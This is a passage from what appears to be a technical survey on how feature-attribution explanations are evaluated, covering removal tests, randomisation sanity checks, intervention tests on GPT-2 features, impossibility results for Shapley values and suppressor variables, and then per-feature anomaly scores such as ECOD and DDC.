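Retraining can also distort the score, because the network can learn from the position of the covered pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple task, in which a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method picks out the object, and ROAR covers it with a plain patch. The retrained network can then use the patch's position to answer, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good method gets a bad score.

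Rong and colleagues measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record only whether each pixel was removed. This network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

They express the problem in terms of mutual information, where $I(A; B)$ is the amount that knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after removal and filling, then

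$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third cancels it only if the mask is hard to work out from the filled image. With a constant fill colour, a network can identify the filled pixels almost perfectly, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the mask's information.

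Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the fill harder to detect by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves for all of them together.

To test the new fill, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −0.01 with the constant fill to 0.61 with the new one. Rankings with and without retraining also became more similar. Their correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other.

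ROAD therefore skips the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. It also runs the test on the model being explained rather than a retrained one, answering the objection in *GANMEX*.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking, as the results for integrated gradients and its three noise-averaging variants show.

| Test | Images | Ranking from best to worst |
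|---|---|---|
| Constant fill, most relevant first, retrained | CIFAR-10 | Plain, VarGrad, squared SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad |
| Constant fill, least relevant first, retrained | CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad, plain, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
| Neighbour fill, either order, retrained | CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad, plain, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad |
| ROAR, as run by Hooker and colleagues | Three larger collections | Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, plain, SmoothGrad |

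Changing only the fill moves SmoothGrad from last place to first. The two variants that did best in Hooker and colleagues' tests come last under the new fill, but the images also differ, so the fill may not be the only reason. Some disagreement between removal orders remains even with the new fill. Rong and colleagues suggest this may be legitimate, since a method can be better at identifying irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

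### Why blurred maps score better

Agreement between removal orders doesn't show that either order measures faithfulness. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running ROAR and ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the test and the type of blur, though some differences were small. The results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

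Song and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the removed area. They removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of birds, then retrained the model.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can largely reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a solid block. A random rectangle therefore scores much better as an explanation under ROAR than random pixels do, although neither contains any information about the model.

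In their formal counterexample, an input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the first. An attribution map points to the first flip for one model and to the second for another, with both models equally common. After ROAR removes the flip that the map points to, a retrained model can still get the label right 75 percent of the time. Processing the map so that it always points to the first flip lowers accuracy to 50 percent, the best possible ROAR score, even though the map no longer depends on the model.

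Averaging out noise may explain part of the gain from blurring, since it can make a map's ranking more useful without adding information, but it can't explain the rectangles. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports similar evidence. Smoothing the maps from its proposed method brought the method's ROAR score level with Grad-CAM's. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so some of these methods' large advantage may come from the shape of their masks.

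### Randomising weights and labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that don't remove any features. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. A faithful map should change a great deal, because this erases what the network learned. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the training images, but its test accuracy is no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't reflect the relationship between images and labels.

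| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays the same | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the two above it) | Stays the same | Not described |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Outline remains, signs scrambled | Outline remains, signs change |

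Guided backpropagation makes sharp, attractive pictures, but this evidence suggests they depend mostly on the image. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to the output of an edge detector, which requires no training. They show that a single layer of random convolutional filters is enough to produce visible edges, because the pattern of active neurons is different around an edge than in a uniform area.

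Multiplying by the input explains the mixed result in the last row. A pixel with the value 0 gets a gradient × input of 0 from any network, trained or random. If 80 percent of an image's pixels are 0, as in a picture of a white digit on black, and two networks have unrelated gradients, the sizes of their gradient × input attributions still have a rank correlation of about 0.98, while the signed values have a correlation of about 0. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern on photographs. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed maps quickly fell to zero.

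*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. Without the multiplication by the input or by its difference from the baseline, attributions from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants all changed when the model's weights were randomized. But these versions no longer satisfy completeness. Users who keep the multiplication should check the signs of the attributions as well as the outline.

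### What the randomisation tests can establish

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result for guided backpropagation may be due to the images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network may respond to it because there is nothing else there, and a trained network should respond to it because the digit determines the label. The correct maps for the two networks could then look alike without any flaw in the method. Photographs with one centred object may cause the same problem.

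In their causal framing, the task confounds the comparison between trained and random networks because it affects both which network gets trained and which images the researcher explains. A fairer test would compare maps over several tasks, including some in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image.

On such tasks, which the next subsection describes, guided backpropagation produced different maps for trained and random networks. This refutes the strong claim that the method is independent of the model, but not the original finding that its maps barely changed on ordinary photographs, where people are most likely to use them. Yona and Greenfeld relied on looking at example maps, whereas Adebayo and colleagues also measured similarity.

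Both sides agree that an explanation has to depend on the model, but this is a weak requirement. A program that seeded a random number generator with a network's weights and drew a map of noise would pass a randomisation test, because its map would change whenever the weights did. Passing such a test is therefore no reason to prefer one method to another, as Yona and Greenfeld conclude about gradient maps and guided backpropagation.

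### Planting the answer in the data

If researchers design the data so that a model can only succeed by using certain features, they know roughly what a faithful attribution should look like. Yona and Greenfeld built one task in which each picture contained a digit and sometimes also a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99 percent accuracy. For the same picture, guided backpropagation and gradient maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

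Another test used pairs of photographs, each showing an object from one of two groups of five classes, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The label for each pair was the class from the first group. In the examples shown, the maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those from untrained or differently trained networks highlighted both objects. The trained network was right about 77 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing, but this accuracy is not high enough to prove that it always ignored the second object.

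Earlier sections described similar tests, including ones on classifiers that used at most ten words and on simulated outliers whose first five features were abnormal. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* notes that comparatively few such tests on tabular data exist for methods designed for particular kinds of model, such as neural networks. Researchers who study anomaly scores apply the same idea by injecting an anomaly into a known feature.

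Researchers who plant a signal in the data know which features determine the label, but not necessarily which ones the model uses. The model may also use others, such as the 12 features without signal in Hooker and colleagues' data. If the data contain two copies of the planted feature, the model can use either. Even knowing which features matter doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them.

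Planted cues are also easier to recognise in a map than real ones, because the person who added a rectangle knows what to look for and the rectangle occupies a definite part of the image. If a model relies on a colour tint over the whole photograph, the map could be faithful but impossible to interpret.

### Intervening on internal features

Some tests of attributions change something inside a language model and measure the effect on its output, as activation patching does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed) uses this approach to test attributions to internal features extracted by a sparse autoencoder.

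A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce the output of one layer of a larger model. It first converts that output into a much longer list of numbers, called internal features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Because so few are active at once, many have a recognisable meaning. To intervene, a researcher changes one number, converts the list back into a layer output, and runs the rest of the model.

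Xie and Al-Moubayed studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using an autoencoder with 32,768 internal features on its seventh layer. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then attributed the probes' outputs to the features using SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, the last two with a mean baseline.

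For the intervention, they increased one internal feature at a time in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in how strongly the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features and compared the effects with the average attributions over 2,000 sentences. The table gives the rank correlations. The "size" columns ignore signs, the "direction" columns include them, and an asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

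| Score | Size, linear probe | Direction, linear probe | Size, neural probe | Direction, neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.26* | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* | −0.01 | Has no sign |

The three attribution methods agreed with each other much more closely (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe, as mentioned earlier) than with the measured effects. This is direct evidence that methods can agree without being faithful to the language model. Even the modest correlations with the size of those effects are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison on ten random samples of 20 internal features, no individual result remained statistically significant after correction for all the tests.

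This design has a gap, because the attributions explain the probes while the interventions measure GPT-2. The correlation of 0.26 for the linear probe mostly reflects how much the probe differs from GPT-2 and how the attributions were averaged. It can't be due to a failure to describe the probe, because the three methods are mathematically identical on a linear probe and describe it exactly.

The averaging matters especially for direction. On the linear probe, an internal feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean over the 2,000 test sentences and its mean over 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the expected difference is zero and its sign is largely chance. We would therefore expect a correlation near zero even if the probe matched GPT-2 well. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, which may be why they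 predicted direction best.

Attributions for single sentences avoid this averaging. Among the internal features active in a given sentence, SHAP values for that sentence had average direction correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 on the two probes, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged values. The averaged values did at least as well for size. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user needs to know how much an internal feature matters or which way it pushes the output.

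Xie and Al-Moubayed also either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a short clause with such a word to a neutral sentence, making 100 pairs of sentences for each kind of edit. They tested whether attributions could pick out the internal features whose activity had changed. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for added words and 0.520 for deleted words.

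Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many internal features, each by too little to detect. Another likely reason is that they appear to have computed the attributions on the edited sentence, where the internal features that responded to the deleted word are inactive and so receive little credit. Either way, attributions for a sentence are a poor guide to what is missing from it.

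The better result, on added words, doesn't show that SHAP identified what was particular to each sentence. A fixed ranking based on the averaged attributions, which is the same for every sentence, also scored 0.792. Every added clause had the same form, so mostly the same internal features probably changed each time. The study covers only one small, old model, one layer, one autoencoder and one simple task, so its figures may not hold for current language models.

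### When faithfulness metrics disagree

Many researchers reduce faithfulness to a single score and rank attribution methods by it. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the Faithfulness Estimate as a popular choice. This score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the attributions match the changes in the prediction that result from changing features.

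The result depends on how the test changes features. In the earlier example, $x_1x_2^2 + 0.4x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), setting each feature to 0 in turn lowers the output by 1, 1 and 0.4. Lowering each feature in turn by one percent reduces the output by 0.010, 0.020 and 0.004. The table gives the correlation of each attribution with these two sets of effects.

| Method | Attribution | Match when features are set to 0 | Match when features fall by 1% |
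|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 1, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | (1, 2, 0.4) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.33, 0.67, 0.4) | 0.33 | 0.84 |

Occlusion ties for first in one column and for last in the other, so the ranking of methods depends on the test, as it did in the experiments of Han and colleagues. Occlusion's perfect score is guaranteed, because the first test repeats the calculation that defines occlusion. Shapley values also score 1.00, even though they are half the measured effects for two of the three features, because the correlation happens to be exact for these few values.

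Real benchmarks have the same difficulty. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics for local explanations of tabular classifiers and concludes that the metrics disagree, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Averaging the metrics has the same drawback as averaging the attribution methods.

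*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes three possible sources of this conflict between faithfulness criteria. Researchers may disagree about what faithfulness is, and therefore about which kinds of facts about the model an explanation must match. They may share a conception of faithfulness but test different claims about the model. Or they may test the same claim but approximate the test differently, for example by estimating the same distribution of replacement values in two ways, in which case they can check whether the approximations converge. The paper argues that the conflict comes mainly from testing different claims. Because faithfulness is a form of accuracy, researchers can assess it only once the claim is definite.

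A bar chart of attributions doesn't come with a testable claim, so the user has to supply one. For example, a user might claim that removing five particular words lowers the score more than removing any other five, and can test this by running the model on the shortened text. To test the claim that the model ignores the postcode column, an auditor should change the postcode on many realistic applications and check whether the output changes, regardless of how the attribution method ranks in a benchmark.

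## What attributions provably cannot show

An experiment can show that an attribution method fails on some model, but not whether a better method would succeed. A proof can sometimes settle that question for a whole family of methods. Researchers have proved limits on three common interpretations of a large attribution: that changing the feature would move the output in a particular direction, that the prediction depends on the feature, and that the feature contains information about the outcome.

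### How the output responds to a change

The three models below each have one feature. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Output if $x$ rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| $\min(1, x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Stays the same |
| $\min(x, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |

Any method that satisfies completeness must return 1 in all three cases, because the output rises by 1 and there is only one feature to credit. The attribution therefore can't show what a small change in $x$ would do. If $x$ were an applicant's income, the attribution could be positive even if a slightly higher income would lower the score.

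Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a user wants to know whether a hypothesis about the model's behaviour near $x$ is true, such as "raising this feature slightly raises the output". The user sees the attribution and applies some decision rule to it, which may involve chance. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering yes among all models for which the hypothesis is true. (This has nothing to do with the axiom of the same name.) Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering no among all models for which the hypothesis is false. For every complete and linear attribution method and every decision rule,

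$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the attribution and answering yes with probability $p$ gives a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, so no rule based on the attribution can beat random guessing in this worst-case sense.

Linearity matters here when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, because it lets each feature's attribution depend only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. The theorem also requires a model class rich enough that a model's behaviour near $x$ doesn't restrict its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this requirement.

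For one feature, the proof starts with two models, one for which the hypothesis is true and one for which it is false. It leaves both unchanged near $x$ but changes them elsewhere until the difference between input and baseline outputs is the same for both. By completeness, their attributions are then equal, so the decision rule returns yes with the same probability $p$ for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$. With several features, the same change can be made to each term of a sum of one-feature functions.

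SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, but their attributions do not justify conclusions about the model's local behaviour. Surveys sometimes describe the theorem loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, say it proves that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. Their attributions are $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, so a user who knows the input and the baseline can work out the weight of any feature that differs between them. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. In the table above, the gradients at 2 are 0.5, 0 and −1, which correctly describe the effect of a small enough change.

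The guarantee is also about the worst case. A trained network may be much smoother than the models in the proof, in which case attributions can be informative. If the slope of a one-feature model changes by at most $M$ per unit of $x$, its slope at the input $x$ is within $M|x - x'|/2$ of its average slope between the baseline $x'$ and $x$. In the example, the average slope is 0.5. With $M = 0.1$, the slope at $x = 2$ must be between 0.4 and 0.6. With $M = 1$, it could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, so even its sign is unknown. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves a related bound for many features, under further conditions on the attribution method. ReLU networks have no finite $M$, because their slope jumps at every kink.

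Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly to solve it. They consider three tasks: describing local behaviour, identifying features the model relies on spuriously, and telling a person what to change to get a different decision. They conclude that querying the model directly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

For a rejected loan applicant, this could mean querying the model with random changes the applicant could realistically make. If 5 percent of those changes would reverse the decision, 59 random queries have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The queries can still miss a change that works only in a very small region, and the model's approval doesn't guarantee that the applicant will repay the loan.

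### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

A user might instead want to know which features a prediction depends on. Under one strict, logic-based definition, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

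Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The problem is therefore not one of sampling error. A later paper, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has an example with just two yes-or-no features:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
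|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The value function $v(S)$ averages the output over all inputs that share the known values, with all four inputs equally likely. This gives $v(\varnothing) = 0.75$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = 1.25$ and $v(\{1, 2\}) = 1$, so the Shapley values are

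$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0.75) + (1 - 1.25)\big] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1.25 - 0.75) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25.$$

The only feature that matters for this prediction, $x_1$, has a Shapley value of zero, because learning it first raises the average output by 0.25 and learning it second lowers the average by the same amount. Interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same here because the features are independent. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of (0.5, 1), which still rank the irrelevant feature, $x_2$, first.

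*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a classifier with four features that returns 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Changing any one of $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ would switch it to 1, while changing only $x_1$ would leave it at 0. Yet $x_1$ has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

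They then checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four such features. In 61.7 percent of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, ignoring signs, for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs, so the share of predictions affected is smaller. Their counts imply that it is about 10 percent, and that an irrelevant feature has the single largest value in about 0.16 percent of predictions. These functions are also not a sample of the models people train.

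*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Shapley value, in functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for every even number of variables from four up, there is a function for which SHAP gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero score.

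### The dispute over Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Critics objected that Shapley values and logical relevance may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that a measure of importance shouldn't give zero to a feature that is crucial for the prediction, or the largest value to a feature that can't help change the prediction. It also argues that the counterexamples disprove an earlier justification of Shapley values that relied on the symmetry property.

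The objection seems mathematically right, and no axiom has failed. In the two-feature example, the model uses $x_2$, which raises the output by 2 when $x_1 = 0$. The Shapley value includes this because half of it measures the effect of learning $x_2$ while $x_1$ is still unknown. But a user who reads a zero as "this feature doesn't matter for my prediction" still draws a false conclusion, and a bar chart includes no warning against that reading.

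The critics of Shapley values have since narrowed their claim. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) blame the value function and keep Shapley's formula. Their replacement scores connect the formula to logical sufficiency. The simplest version is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

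In the two-feature example, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. In the four-feature example, the output is guaranteed only once $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all fixed, so they get one third each and $x_1$ gets 0.

These scores can't be negative, and they add up to 1 whatever the output is, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. They also depend on what counts as the same output. For $f(x) = 1000x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is 0 or 1, guaranteeing the exact output requires fixing both features, so each scores one half. For regression models, Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs within a tolerance $\delta$ as the same. With $\delta = 1$, $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0, but the user has to choose $\delta$.

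The guarantee must hold for every possible input, including combinations that never occur in practice. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* also finds the proposed value functions at least as hard to compute as the ones they replace. It suggests simple changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of the desired properties.

### Suppressor variables

Even an attribution that describes the model correctly can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. This can happen with the model $x_1 - x_2$ from the previous section, where $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction although $x_2$ alone carries no information about the signal.

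If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the input is (3, 2) and the output is 1. If both features have mean zero, the interventional Shapley values are (3, −2). If signal and noise are also independent and standard normal, the conditional values are (1.25, −0.25), because the expected signal given only $x_1 = 3$ is 1.5, and adding $x_2$ corrects this to 1. Both versions give $x_2$ a non-zero attribution.

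Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that this undermines most of the purposes people use attributions for. Their statistical association property requires any feature with a significant non-zero attribution to be statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all lack this property. They note that whether Shapley values in general have it may depend on the value function.

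A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In one of their examples, the noise in $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$ but not identical to it. If the noise has variance 0.8, $x_2$ has variance 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, their formula gives $x_2$ a slightly larger weight than $x_1$.

In one medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a large attribution for age might conclude that the disease is related to age, or reject a sound model for relying on a feature that seems irrelevant. A hiring model might also use a protected attribute to correct for bias in another column. An attribution can't distinguish this from discrimination, because the difference depends on how the data arose as well as on the model $f$.

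Removal tests don't detect the problem. In the signal example, a model without $x_2$ can explain only half of the signal's variance, while a model with both features predicts the signal perfectly. A test that removes $x_2$ and measures accuracy therefore favors methods that give credit to $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues say examples like this raise doubts about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the real world, a change in the noise changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, so the output stays the same. But if the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and returns 0, the prediction jumps from 1 to 3. For an engineer who wants to know which sensors the model needs, $x_2$ should get credit.

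The association property also has a drawback when features interact. Suppose the target is 1 if two fair coins differ and 0 if they match. Each coin alone is independent of the target, so a method that satisfies the property for each feature separately cannot give either coin credit. This makes the property a questionable requirement for discovering interactions, which Haufe and colleagues list among the purposes of explanation.

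### Rebuilding attribution from definitions

Haufe and colleagues blame the habit of designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards. They propose starting with what a particular user needs to know, stating that as a formal problem, and then designing a method to solve it. Researchers would analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers before improving secondary qualities such as robustness. The definition of a correct explanation would depend on what the user needs to know.

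Pattern is one method that fits this approach. It scores each feature separately by its covariance with the output of a fitted linear model, instead of using the model's weights. In the signal example, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Pattern gives the suppressor $x_2$ zero importance. PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to non-linear models.

Pattern is less useful for finding out what the model computes. In the earlier example of a model $f(x) = x_1$ whose two features have a correlation of 0.8, the features' covariances with the output are 1 and 0.8, so the second feature gets substantial credit although the model ignores it.

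*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau) starts from the model instead of the data. It first defines attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. A weighted sum of many such functions can approximate any continuous model on a bounded range, so adding up their attributions gives an attribution for the model. This construction keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition, which requires models with nearly identical outputs everywhere to have nearly identical attributions.

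Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a classical theorem to show that every such attribution is an integral of the model's output:

$$\phi_j(x) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y).$$

The measure $\mu_{j,x}$ sets the weight of each possible input $y$ in the attribution of feature $j$. One choice fixes feature $j$ at its current value and averages the output over all values of the other features. For ReLU networks, the integral becomes a weighted sum with one term for each region where the network is linear.

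In this framework, attributions need not be complete, and a feature the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution. For $f(x) = x_1$ at (1, 1), with both features ranging from 0 to 1, the averaging choice gives (1, 0.5). These attributions add up to 1.5 although the output is 1, and the ignored feature $x_2$ gets 0.5. Subtracting the model's average output from each attribution gives (0.5, 0), which is complete for this model but not for models with interactions. For example, the output of $x_1x_2$ at the same input exceeds its average by 0.75, but the two attributions add up to only 0.5.

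The continuity condition also excludes gradients and integrated gradients, because a ripple too small to affect the output noticeably can have very steep slopes. For the same reason, an attribution that satisfies the condition can't be used to determine the slope at $x$, so giving up completeness doesn't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified.

The user still has to choose the measure. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest choosing one that maximises recall, the share of truly important features that the attribution finds. This requires knowing in advance which features are important, and the best measures generally differ from one model to another.

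## How anomaly scores are computed for single features

The z-score compares a value only with the feature's mean and standard deviation. Other per-feature anomaly scores compare it with the feature's whole distribution, with a prediction from the other features, or with the output of a model that compresses the whole input. Different scores can rank different features as the most unusual, and some can rank the wrong feature highest no matter how large the fault is.

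### Tail probabilities

A mean and a standard deviation describe a skewed feature poorly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, instead count how many of the $n$ rows of data have a value at least as extreme. For feature $j$ with value $x_j$, the two tail probabilities are

$$L_j = \frac{\#\{\text{rows with a value} \le x_j\}}{n}, \qquad R_j = \frac{\#\{\text{rows with a value} \ge x_j\}}{n}.$$

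The feature's score is the negative natural logarithm of one of these tail probabilities. A value in the middle of the data scores about 0.7, and a value with a tail probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9. If the features are independent, their tail probabilities multiply, so their scores add up to a score for the whole row. ECOD computes this sum three times, using the left tail for every feature, the right tail for every feature, and the tail that each feature's skew points to, and keeps the largest sum. Each term in that sum is the feature's exact contribution to the row's score.

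Li and colleagues report that ECOD outperformed 11 other detectors on 30 benchmark datasets. However, its scores depend only on the order of the values, so the highest of 1,000 bearing temperatures scores 6.9 whether it is 70 °C or 700 °C.

Tail probabilities also fail to flag values in a gap in the middle of a distribution. If a pump's bearing is at 20 °C half the time and at 60 °C the other half, a reading of 40 °C scores only about 0.7. A histogram-based method, such as HBOS, handles this better. It divides the feature's range into bins and uses the negative logarithm of the share of data in the reading's bin as the score, so an almost empty bin gives a high score wherever it lies. However, the user has to choose the bins.

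Adding up the scores can hide a single unusual feature. With 100 independent features, each right-tail score averages 1, and the total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One feature at 6.9 raises the expected total by only about 6.

### What single-feature scores miss

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. Values of 1.5 and −1.5 are both ordinary for either feature, but one feature is rarely 1.5 when the other is −1.5. If $x_2 = -1.5$, $x_1$ has an expected value of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so $x_1 = 1.5$ is 4.5 standard deviations above its expected value.

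| Point | z-scores | Usual ECOD total | Distance of $x_1$ from its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 standard deviations |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 1.5 and −1.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 standard deviations |

The z-scores have the same magnitude in both rows. ECOD usually gives the harmless point the higher total, because it assumes the features are independent and the harmless point is in the same tail for both features.

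In a table of 297 cars described in *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026), the Fiat 500 Abarth's width is unremarkable on its own but small for a car with its top speed and acceleration. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) concludes that checking features one at a time reliably finds only rather extreme values.

### Predicting each feature from the others

Statisticians call an unusual entry in a table a cellwise outlier, as opposed to an unusual row. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2016), in *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, look for such entries with an algorithm called DDC:

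1. Standardise each feature with estimates of its centre and spread that outliers barely affect. Treat any value whose standardised size exceeds 2.576 as missing when predicting other values. About 1 percent of normal values exceed this cutoff.
2. For each pair of features with a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, fit a line that predicts one from the other.
3. Predict each value by averaging the predictions from these lines, with more weight for stronger correlations. The average includes the value itself unless step 1 removed it.
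4. Rescale the predictions, because averaging makes them too small.
5. Subtract the prediction $\hat z_j$ from the standardised value $z_j$, and divide by the usual size $s_j$ of this difference:

$$r_j = \frac{z_j - \hat z_j}{s_j}.$$

The residual $r_j$ is the per-feature anomaly score, and DDC flags the value if $|r_j|$ exceeds 2.576. Its sign shows whether the value is too high or too low. Because DDC uses separate lines, a faulty value has a limited effect on the prediction: it enters only one term of the average and can't exceed the cutoff there. In an ordinary regression on all the other features at once, one extreme value could ruin the prediction.

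On the car data, DDC flagged several properties of the Land Rover Defender, none of which stood out on its own. It also flagged the Ssangyong Rodius's listed acceleration time of zero seconds to 62 mph. A z-score based on the median missed this impossible value at the same cutoff, although Hubert and colleagues point out that it is easy to see in a plot of the column.

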